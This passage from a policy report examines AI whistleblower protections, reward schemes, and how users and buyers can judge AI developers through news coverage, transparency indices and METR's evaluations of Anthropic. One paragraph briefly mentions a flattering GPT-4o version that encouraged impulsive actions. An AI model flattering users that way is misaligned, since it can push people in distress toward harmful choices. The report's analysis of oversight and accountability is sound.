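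The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover her without any threshold of 50 deaths. Its standard, a "substantial and specific danger", has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. But the bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues object that she would then have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response. Her employer could point to a weak filter as evidence that it had responded.

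Neither American text protects an insider who goes to a journalist. In Europe she may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the federal bill, with an exception for classified information. They argue that at present, even someone who has exhausted the official channels loses all protection by speaking publicly.

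SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Even if that was the reason, SB 53 might not have protected those conversations. An evaluator's researcher who tests a company's model under a partnership works for neither the company nor one of its contractors, so Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill would not protect her from retaliation by the company.

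### A contractor who reports a lawful but discriminatory product

Suppose a contractor tests a speech-recognition system and finds that it misunderstands people with certain regional accents three times as often as other people. The company knows this and plans to sell the system anyway, which no law forbids.

SB 53 doesn't protect the contractor, because he isn't an employee, the problem isn't catastrophic, and the company has broken no law. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but an amendment removed them, according to the California Legislature's analysis. AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour, so the change left out people who are well placed to notice problems.

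The EU's rules and the federal bill both cover contractors, but they probably wouldn't protect this contractor for his report. In Europe, he would have to show a breach of EU law. The directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, so a lawyer might find an argument for him, but the contractor couldn't rely on it. Under the federal bill, unfair treatment alone does not count as a danger to public health, public safety or national security.

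Legal protection might depend on how the product is used. If ambulance services used the system to transcribe emergency calls, its errors could kill people, and the federal standard would probably cover a warning about them. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o would have been a borderline case. It encouraged impulsive actions, which may endanger someone in distress, but a tester who only felt that something was off could hardly have described a specific danger.

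A bill from October 2026 might help with some consumer products. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes protection for people who disclose wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Under the bill, the contractor could report false advertising if the speech company had advertised equal accuracy for all accents, but without such a claim he would be no better protected than before.

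### What a dismissed employee could recover

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so the outcome of a case depends heavily on who has to prove what. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That would make it harder for a company to win with a vague claim of misconduct. California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, and Gitau and colleagues would add this presumption to the federal bill. But under such a presumption, an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report to make the dismissal harder.

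SB 53 also lets a judge intervene before the case is over if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The federal bill has no such rule. This matters most to engineers on employer-sponsored visas, who may have to leave the country long before a court decides. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and to let the employee stay and work while her complaint is pending.

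California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. Gitau and colleagues propose federal fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or $5 million for the same company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies of its own, although employees can also use the remedies in California's general labour law.

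The federal bill's double back pay may only replace lost income for someone whose employer pays her largely in shares. Take an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half in cash and half in shares, and who wins her case after a year without work. If the court counts only the cash, double back pay comes to $557,000, which replaces what she lost but adds nothing for the risk she took. If the court counts the shares as well, she gets $1,114,000. Gitau and colleagues say the law on unvested shares is unsettled, and they want Congress to include them explicitly.

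Contracts can silence people before any of these remedies apply. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Under the federal bill, employees could not sign away their rights, including by agreeing to settle disputes in private arbitration. But neither stops a company from paying an employee to promise not to criticise it in public, as long as the contract allows protected reports. OpenAI's old exit contracts would have needed an exception for reports to the authorities, but under these rules alone they could still have discouraged Daniel Kokotajlo from talking to a newspaper.

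Employees may also obey a clause that no court would enforce, because they don't know it's unenforceable or can't afford to find out. The SEC deals with this through a rule against impeding people who want to report to it, and the rule applies even if a contract never stopped anyone. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying that rule for AI.

### Do rewards bring more insiders forward?

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. An AI insider could qualify for reporting that her company had deceived investors, for instance about a model's safety, but not for reporting a danger that the company had honestly disclosed.

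The best-known evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. The federal False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered, and healthcare companies receive a great deal of government money. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were less likely to be available.

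That is a large difference, and it appeared even though whistleblowers fared badly. In 82% of cases where the employee's name was known, they lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways. Its employees may see fraudulent bills more often, or feel more strongly about harm to patients. The study also includes only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees stayed silent.

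The size of the effect in AI would also depend on whether insiders expected to be paid. The law firm Debevoise reports in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the SEC awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years, and suggests that closer scrutiny of claims was one reason. By March 2026, the firm had counted only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current leadership.

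### What a reward would be worth at an AI company

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares, more than six times as much. A scheme that copied the SEC's rules would pay nothing for a single violation, because those rules require sanctions of more than $1 million.

The earlier example of an insider's choice shows how little $300,000 would change. She had a 50% chance of losing $3 million and a 20% chance of getting the problem fixed, so she needed to value the repair at more than $7.5 million. A reward adds its own expected value to her side of the calculation. If s is her chance of receiving a reward of R, she reports when

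**r × V + s × R > q × K**

Suppose s is 20% as well. A $300,000 reward is then worth $60,000 to her on average, against an expected loss of $1.5 million.

| Invented case | Reward if it is paid | Value she must place on the repair |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | $0 | $7.5 million |
| 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million | $300,000 | $7.2 million |
| 30% of $10 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |
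| 30% of $25 million | $7.5 million | $0 |
| No reward, but she can recover half of what she loses | $0 | $3.75 million |

The third row uses a penalty of $10 million, the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 before amendments reduced it to $1 million. The penalty would have to be $25 million for the reward to cover her whole expected loss. The last row suggests that if lawmakers keep penalties low, they could help insiders more by protecting their shares than by offering them a percentage of the penalty.

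Higher penalties would change this. The EU can fine companies €35 million or more for prohibited AI practices. A 30% share of €35 million would be €10.5 million, but EU rules offer whistleblowers no share. New York City's council has considered giving whistleblowers a share of fines under a proposed AI law. The value of that share would again depend on the size of the fines and how often the city collected them.

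### False reports, trade secrets and moral motives

Rewards might tempt people to report problems that don't exist. Reward programmes limit this by paying only after a successful case, so a false report normally earns nothing. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards in healthcare produced more frivolous lawsuits. Agencies still have to read weak claims, and the SEC complained to Congress in 2025 about frivolous applications for awards.

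Rewards can also draw reports away from the people who could fix a problem fastest. The US Justice Department runs a pilot programme that pays for information about certain corporate crimes, but only if the government doesn't already have it. Debevoise points out that an employee may therefore go to prosecutors before telling her company. Under the programme, a company may avoid prosecution if it reports its own misconduct within 120 days of an internal complaint, so it has a reason to hurry too. Debevoise advises companies that want to avoid such cases to investigate quickly and take even vague or angry complaints seriously, which would also help insiders.

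Companies worry more about their secrets. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and get the rival's research from her. Since 2016, federal law has allowed people to reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

These rules may not fully protect the researcher in the first test case. SB 53 forbids her employer to punish her for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover reports of such risks. If the company sued her for revealing a secret, a court might have to decide whether the lawsuit was itself retaliation. She can reduce this danger by describing the risk without giving technical details, but her report would then be less convincing.

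Money might also displace the moral motives that most well-known whistleblowers seem to have had. For *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different laws, and concluded that a reward may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already feel strongly that something is wrong. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found little sign of this in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, a laboratory experiment in which participants could report wrongdoing for real money. Rewards made them more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the influence of social approval.

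One study used imagined cases and the other used small sums in a laboratory, so their results don't contradict each other outright. Neither tested people who might lose millions. A modest reward could be the worst choice for AI insiders, since $300,000 is too little to cover the risk but enough for a company to call the whistleblower greedy.

### Reporting inside the company

Many problems would never need to reach a regulator if employees trusted their own company's reporting system. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

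The quarterly reports to directors may be the most useful part. A chief executive who wants to launch on time can ignore a worried engineer more easily than they can ignore a director who has read the engineer's warning and may later have to explain why the company didn't act.

SB 53 doesn't define a "reasonable" reporting process, so the company's lawyers could run it even though their duty is to the company. LawAI also notes that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only eight people have seen a test result, the company can narrow its search to those eight. An employee can use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly misreads a test could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her job for it, and have no claim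 under SB 53.

Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the reporting channel, independently of executives and lawyers. They also favour fixed deadlines. The EU's directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, so an employee who hears nothing by then knows that something has gone wrong.

Outsiders can judge companies' internal reporting systems only if the companies publish their policies, and few have. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, compared seven AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, though Anthropic later prepared to publish its own. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their internal reporting policies.

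A published policy lets job applicants compare employers and lets lawyers point out gaps before anyone gets hurt. Publication doesn't show whether the company follows the policy, or whether employees know and trust it. Many of the people interviewed for *Call on AI Companies* lacked that knowledge or trust.

Better evidence should begin to appear in 2027. From that January, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received from covered employees under SB 53. The summaries will leave out problems that employees reported only within their company, whether the company fixed or hid them.

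### When the conduct is lawful and nobody can act

Suppose SB 53 works perfectly for the researcher who reports the model that helps with biological weapons, so that her employer doesn't retaliate and the Attorney General reads her report. LawAI still sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene if the company has followed its published framework and broken no other law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either.

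The Attorney General can pass the insider's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. One of them might persuade the company to delay the release, or propose a new law. But the state must weigh trade secrets and security before sharing the report, which is exempt from California's public records law. The public may never learn of the warning, so the company's reputation may not suffer.

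Suppose the law cut her chance of losing $3 million from 50% to 10%, reducing her expected loss from $1.5 million to $300,000. But if the chance that anyone acts on her report were 1% instead of 20%, she would still have to value the repair at more than $30 million, four times as much as before she had any protection. Ganz and Koch therefore think that an agency with the power to act matters as much as the protection itself. Without such an agency, she may only be able to tell the public, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her if she did.

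## What can users conclude about a developer they cannot check?

If an insider warns California's Attorney General about a dangerous model, the warning may stay confidential, and people may keep using the model unaware of the warning. Users have to judge a developer by how its product behaves when they use it and by what the company, journalists and outside evaluators publish. They can infer little from the product's behavior about how carefully the developer made it.

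### What using a product can't reveal

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can see the colour of a chair before buying it, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. With a credence good, the buyer can't judge the quality even after using it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repairs are a standard example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing.

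An AI product is partly a credence good, meaning that users can't judge some of its qualities even after using it. In May 2024, Google's search engine suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and anyone who read the answer could see that it was wrong. But people who used Apple's voice assistant, Siri, couldn't tell that contractors were listening to some of their recordings. They learned of it from The Guardian, and Apple then apologised and began asking for permission. Users also can't tell from a chatbot's answers where the developer got its training data, or whether the developer skipped a safety test.

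Even a fault that shows up in conversations may be too rare for one person to notice. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Someone who has had 500 conversations with it has a 95% chance of never having seen the fault. If a billion people each have one conversation a week, about 100,000 of them will get dangerous advice every week.

### When does news coverage make safety pay?

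Users who can't inspect a product may still learn about it from the news. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model to find out when news coverage would be enough to make selfish developers build safe products.

In the model, a developer chooses whether to make its product safe, and a user chooses whether to adopt it. The developer gains b if the user adopts it, and has an extra cost c if it makes the product safe. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow a reliable news source, which takes money or effort to use and judges each developer correctly with probability q. The rest follow a free but unreliable source whose recommendations are no better than chance.

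| Type of user | Developer's payoff if unsafe | Developer's payoff if safe | Gain from being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 | −c | −c |
| Always adopts | b | b − c | −c |
| Follows the unreliable source | 0.5b | 0.5b − c | −c |
| Follows the reliable source | (1 − q)b | qb − c | (2q − 1)b − c |

Only users who follow the reliable source reward safety. They adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. If these users make up a share x of the population, the developer's average gain from being safe is x(2q − 1)b − c. Safe development therefore pays only if

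**x(2q − 1)b > c**

Suppose adoption is worth 4 to the developer and safety costs 1, the same ratio as in several simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues.

| Accuracy of the reliable source (q) | Share of users who must follow it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 60% | 125% (impossible) |

News coverage that is accurate 62.5% of the time or less can't make safety worthwhile for developers, even if everyone follows it. Journalists who cover AI companies may often be no more accurate than this, because most of the evidence is inside the company. An insider who talks to them can raise their accuracy, which helps users who will never read the insider's documents.

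### Why users stop paying attention

Good information can also have effects that make it seem unnecessary. Suppose a safe product is worth 4 to a user and an unsafe one is worth −8. Following the reliable source, which is right 90% of the time, reduces her payoff by 0.5. The table shows her average payoff from each way of deciding.

| Share of developers that are safe | Always adopt | Follow the reliable source | Never adopt | Best choice |
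|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5.6 | −0.42 | 0 | Never adopt |
| 50% | −2 | 0.9 | 0 | Follow the source |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.22 | 0 | Follow the source |
| 95% | 3.4 | 2.88 | 0 | Always adopt |

When 95% of developers are safe, a user who follows the source pays for it, misses the safe products it wrongly warns against, and avoids very few unsafe ones. With these figures, the source is no longer worth its cost once more than about 88% of developers are safe, so users begin to adopt everything. When fewer than 31% of users follow the source, developers can profit by cutting safety. Unsafe products then spread until the source is worth paying for again, and the cycle restarts.

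The population can also get stuck. If fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, users do best to avoid AI, so nobody follows the news and no developer gains by becoming safe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their model from more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% ended in this state. Smaller simulated populations, in which users and developers occasionally tried a new strategy at random, consistently escaped it.

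### Checking the same developer again and again

Most people use a chatbot repeatedly and can leave if it lets them down. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game in which each check of a product reduces the user's payoff. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users in the model always adopt the product, and some never do. Others check every round at first and leave if the product turns out to be unsafe. Some of these users check only occasionally after several safe rounds.

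Even a small group of users who check can make safety more profitable for a developer. In one set of examples, each user deals with a developer for ten rounds. The developer gains 4 per round from adoption, safety costs it 0.5, and it pays a penalty of 0.1 if its product is unsafe. A user who always adopts is therefore worth 3.9 per round to an unsafe developer and 3.5 to a safe one, which favors cutting safety. But a user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first round, so the developer averages only 0.39 per round from that user. If 12% of users check and the rest always adopt, an unsafe developer earns about 3.48 per round from the average user, slightly less than a safe one, so the users who check also protect the rest.

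Users who check also have a reason to stop, since those who never check get the same safe product without the effort. Bashir and colleagues found three outcomes that can last.

| Long-run outcome | When it can last |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts | An unsafe product does users more harm than good |
| Developers are unsafe and everyone adopts | An unsafe product is still better for users than none, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
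| Developers are safe and everyone adopts | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

They conclude that the third outcome requires penalties above the extra cost of safety and a checking cost low enough for users to keep checking at least occasionally. Once everyone trusts the developers, only the penalty stops them from cutting safety. A low checking cost can partly make up for a weak penalty, though. With the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, simulated developers still became safe when checking cost very little. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1 users eventually gave up on the products.

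Where no law sets a penalty, it would have to come from somewhere else, such as a contract or lost goodwill.

### What the two models leave out

Both models cover only harm to the person who uses the product. A user who checks a hiring tool may find that it works well for her company even though it rejects qualified applicants. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that their model doesn't capture biased decisions, copyright violations or political polarisation.

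Bashir and colleagues also assume that a user who checks learns the truth. That makes sense for wrong answers, which she can catch by looking them up, but not for the parts of a product that are credence goods. In the news model, the reliable source makes random mistakes, but real journalists and commentators may consistently favor or oppose a company, and most people hear from several who contradict one another.

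In each model, users are equally able to switch, and developers don't advertise, influence the press or compete on speed. The thresholds of 31% and 12% are therefore not estimates for the real market. The direction of the effects is more reliable. Developers have more reason to be careful when outside information is accurate, checking is easy, and many customers will leave over what they learn.

### Which evidence would be hard to fake?

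A long guarantee on a washing machine is evidence that the machine is reliable, because the guarantee would be expensive for a company whose machines break. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence called this kind of evidence a signal. A signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if sending it would cost the bad ones more than they would gain.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million if customers believed it was careful. Publishing a set of principles costs $1 million whether the developer is careful or not, so both kinds of developer would publish them and customers would learn nothing from them. Letting outsiders test its models and publish the results costs $10 million in staff time. A careless developer would also expect to lose $100 million from what the outsiders found, so only a careful one would allow the tests.

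The table ranks the main signals roughly from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Signal | What faking it would take | What users still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and advertising | A marketing budget | Almost anything about testing |
| Published policy | Promises the company doesn't intend to keep | Whether staff follow it |
| Company's own safety report | Favourable tests and careful wording, or false statements that may break the law | What the company left out |
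| Transparency score | A large number of invented details that staff or rivals could expose | Whether the conduct it discloses is good |
| Outside evaluation | Deceiving specialists or restricting what they see | Whatever the evaluators couldn't examine or publish |
| Resignation at great personal cost | Someone willing to give up a fortune for a warning they don't believe | Whether the warning is correct |

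The order can change with the details. An evaluation that the company pays for and edits may be worth less than a frank safety report. A published policy is worth more if outsiders can check its promises.

Resignations are evidence against a company, although people also leave for reasons unrelated to ethics. A lack of resignations is weaker evidence in a company's favor, because a developer can keep unhappy researchers by paying them well.

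### What transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies.

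| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. The researchers replaced some questions and made others stricter, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs no longer published the computing power and energy it used for training, as it had in 2024. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before.

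Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Most of them published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a customer can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

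Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies that belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, the index encourages a minimum level of disclosure but gives the leading companies little reason to disclose more.

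A high transparency score doesn't mean that a product is safe, because a company could publish every detail of a reckless training process and still score well. Companies rank in a different order when they are graded on safety. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, and that Anthropic came first overall and in five of six areas.

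The same experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used. He said that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. A customer who cares mainly about military use would learn very little from Anthropic's overall grade.

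### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can see evidence a company won't publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

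METR had been working at Anthropic since August, trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

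METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

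The reason for withholding the evidence is plausible. If Anthropic had found a faster way to train models, publishing it could help rivals speed up too, which people worried about a race would not want. But a developer could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell which kind of evidence was withheld.

The redactions matter because the remaining evidence is weaker. METR's analysis of test scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A reader who wants to be as confident as METR has to trust its judgement of documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

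Even so, the public learned of a doubt that Anthropic had not stated plainly. In August, the company had written in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was also just below two, but that the company added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

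The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a different impression from the one Anthropic gave its evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. It also said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

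An evaluator can also accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The evidence included a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other later evidence supported it. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion without good grounds for it.

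### How independent is an outside evaluation?

Assessments labelled "independent" vary widely. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. This is better than the company's word alone, but much weaker than an inspection in which the inspector decides what to examine.

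Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

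METR's willingness to publish criticism counts in its favour. It found inadequate evidence in one Anthropic report and a possibly missed threshold in another. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but customers and journalists would notice, and many would ask what it wanted to hide. But friendships may influence how an evaluator reads ambiguous evidence, which is harder to detect than a refusal to publish.

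In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then examine the hidden evidence without handing it to Anthropic's competitors, and the company couldn't choose what they saw.

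### What silence from insiders is worth

Users may reason that if a company were hiding something serious, somebody there would have said so. The strength of this argument depends on how likely insiders are to speak out. Many stay silent because they fear retaliation or doubt that anyone will act.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 developers have a serious hidden problem. Suppose also that an insider has a 10% chance of warning the public within a year if there is a problem, and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm if there isn't. After a year, the public would have heard no warning about 180 of the developers with a problem and 784 of those without one. Of these 964 developers, 18.7% have a hidden problem, so a year without a warning lowers the chance of one only slightly from the original 20%.

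Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers:

**P(problem given silence) = P(silence given problem) × P(problem) ÷ P(silence)**

Here P means probability. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.964, or 18.7%. Silence would be much stronger evidence if insiders usually spoke out.

| Chance that an insider speaks out if there is a problem | Chance of a problem after a year of silence | Chance of a problem after a public warning |
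|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 56% |
| 40% | 13% | 83% |
| 80% | 5% | 91% |

All three rows start from a 20% chance of a problem and a 2% chance of a false alarm. In the first row, a warning changes the estimate far more than silence does, because warnings are rare whether or not a company has a serious problem. A warning still leaves a 44% chance that there is no serious problem, so a reader should look at the evidence behind it before deciding.

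Several quiet years are only slightly reassuring. Even if each year brought a separate 10% chance of disclosure, five years of silence would lower the estimate only from 20% to about 14%. The actual drop would be smaller, since an employee who kept quiet last year probably has the same reasons to do so this year.

The same reasoning makes it risky to compare companies by how much their staff criticize them in public. If one company lets people speak freely and another makes them sign strict contracts, staff at the first will complain more even if both companies have the same problems. A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence, because companies report few of their own incidents.

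### What an individual user can do

Investigating a developer is rarely worth one person's time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a product has a serious hidden fault, and an investigation would find it 60% of the time. If the fault would cost the user $500, the investigation is worth $15 to her on average (5% × 60% × $500), which wouldn't pay for an afternoon of reading safety reports.

Users who cannot check a developer can still limit the harm a hidden fault could do them. They can check answers before acting on them, and keep anything they couldn't bear to see published out of the chat. A bad cover letter does little damage, but someone with chest pain should call a doctor, however good the chatbot's advice has been.

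To choose between developers, she can follow one or two sources that don't depend on the companies for money, and give outsiders' findings more weight than a company's account of itself. Often she will have to conclude that she doesn't know whether a developer is careful. She can still use the product for tasks where the answer doesn't matter much.

### What a large customer can ask for

The same investigation is worth $300,000 to a company that would lose $10 million from the same fault. If it costs $100,000, the company should pay for it. A large customer can also test a model on its own data before signing a contract, and again after each new release.

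It can also ask for contract terms that individuals can't get. These can give the customer confidential access to full evaluation results, require the developer to report incidents within a few days, and let the customer leave without a penalty if the developer weakens its safety policy. A court can then enforce what would otherwise be voluntary promises.

Developers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. In the transparency index, the four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. Their customers may have demanded this, but four companies are too few to rule out other explanations, and IBM alone accounts for much of their lead.

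A business that buys a tool for screening job applicants should also check how the tool treats people who never get an interview, because they cannot check this themselves.

### What a public buyer should require

When a court or welfare office buys an AI system, the people affected by the system usually can't choose another provider. A defendant, for example, can't ask for a judge who uses different software. The agency is the only customer, so if it doesn't look for harm to defendants or claimants, the developer has little commercial reason to look for it either.

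A public agency buying an AI system should test it on the kinds of people it will affect, and publish the results unless doing so would create a security risk. It can require outside evaluators whom the developer doesn't pay and whose reports the developer doesn't edit. If the developer needs to protect trade secrets, the evaluators can show the full evidence to the agency in confidence and publish a list of what they left out, as METR did. The agency can also give the developer's staff and contractors a way to report problems to it directly.

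Public agencies can have more influence if they buy together. In the news model, developers did better by acting safely once users who followed an accurate source made up 31% of demand. If governments that together made up a similar share of a developer's sales refused to buy without a satisfactory evaluation, they could have the same effect even if private customers ignored the evaluation. They would have to agree on what counts as satisfactory, and a mistake in a shared evaluation would affect all of them.

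Governments sometimes want a product for reasons that conflict with caution. For example, the US Department of War wanted fewer limits on its use of AI than Anthropic was willing to accept. A procurement office may not ask hard questions if it answers to the same minister as the people who want the system. The evaluation should therefore also go to someone outside that chain of command, such as a legislative committee or a national audit office.
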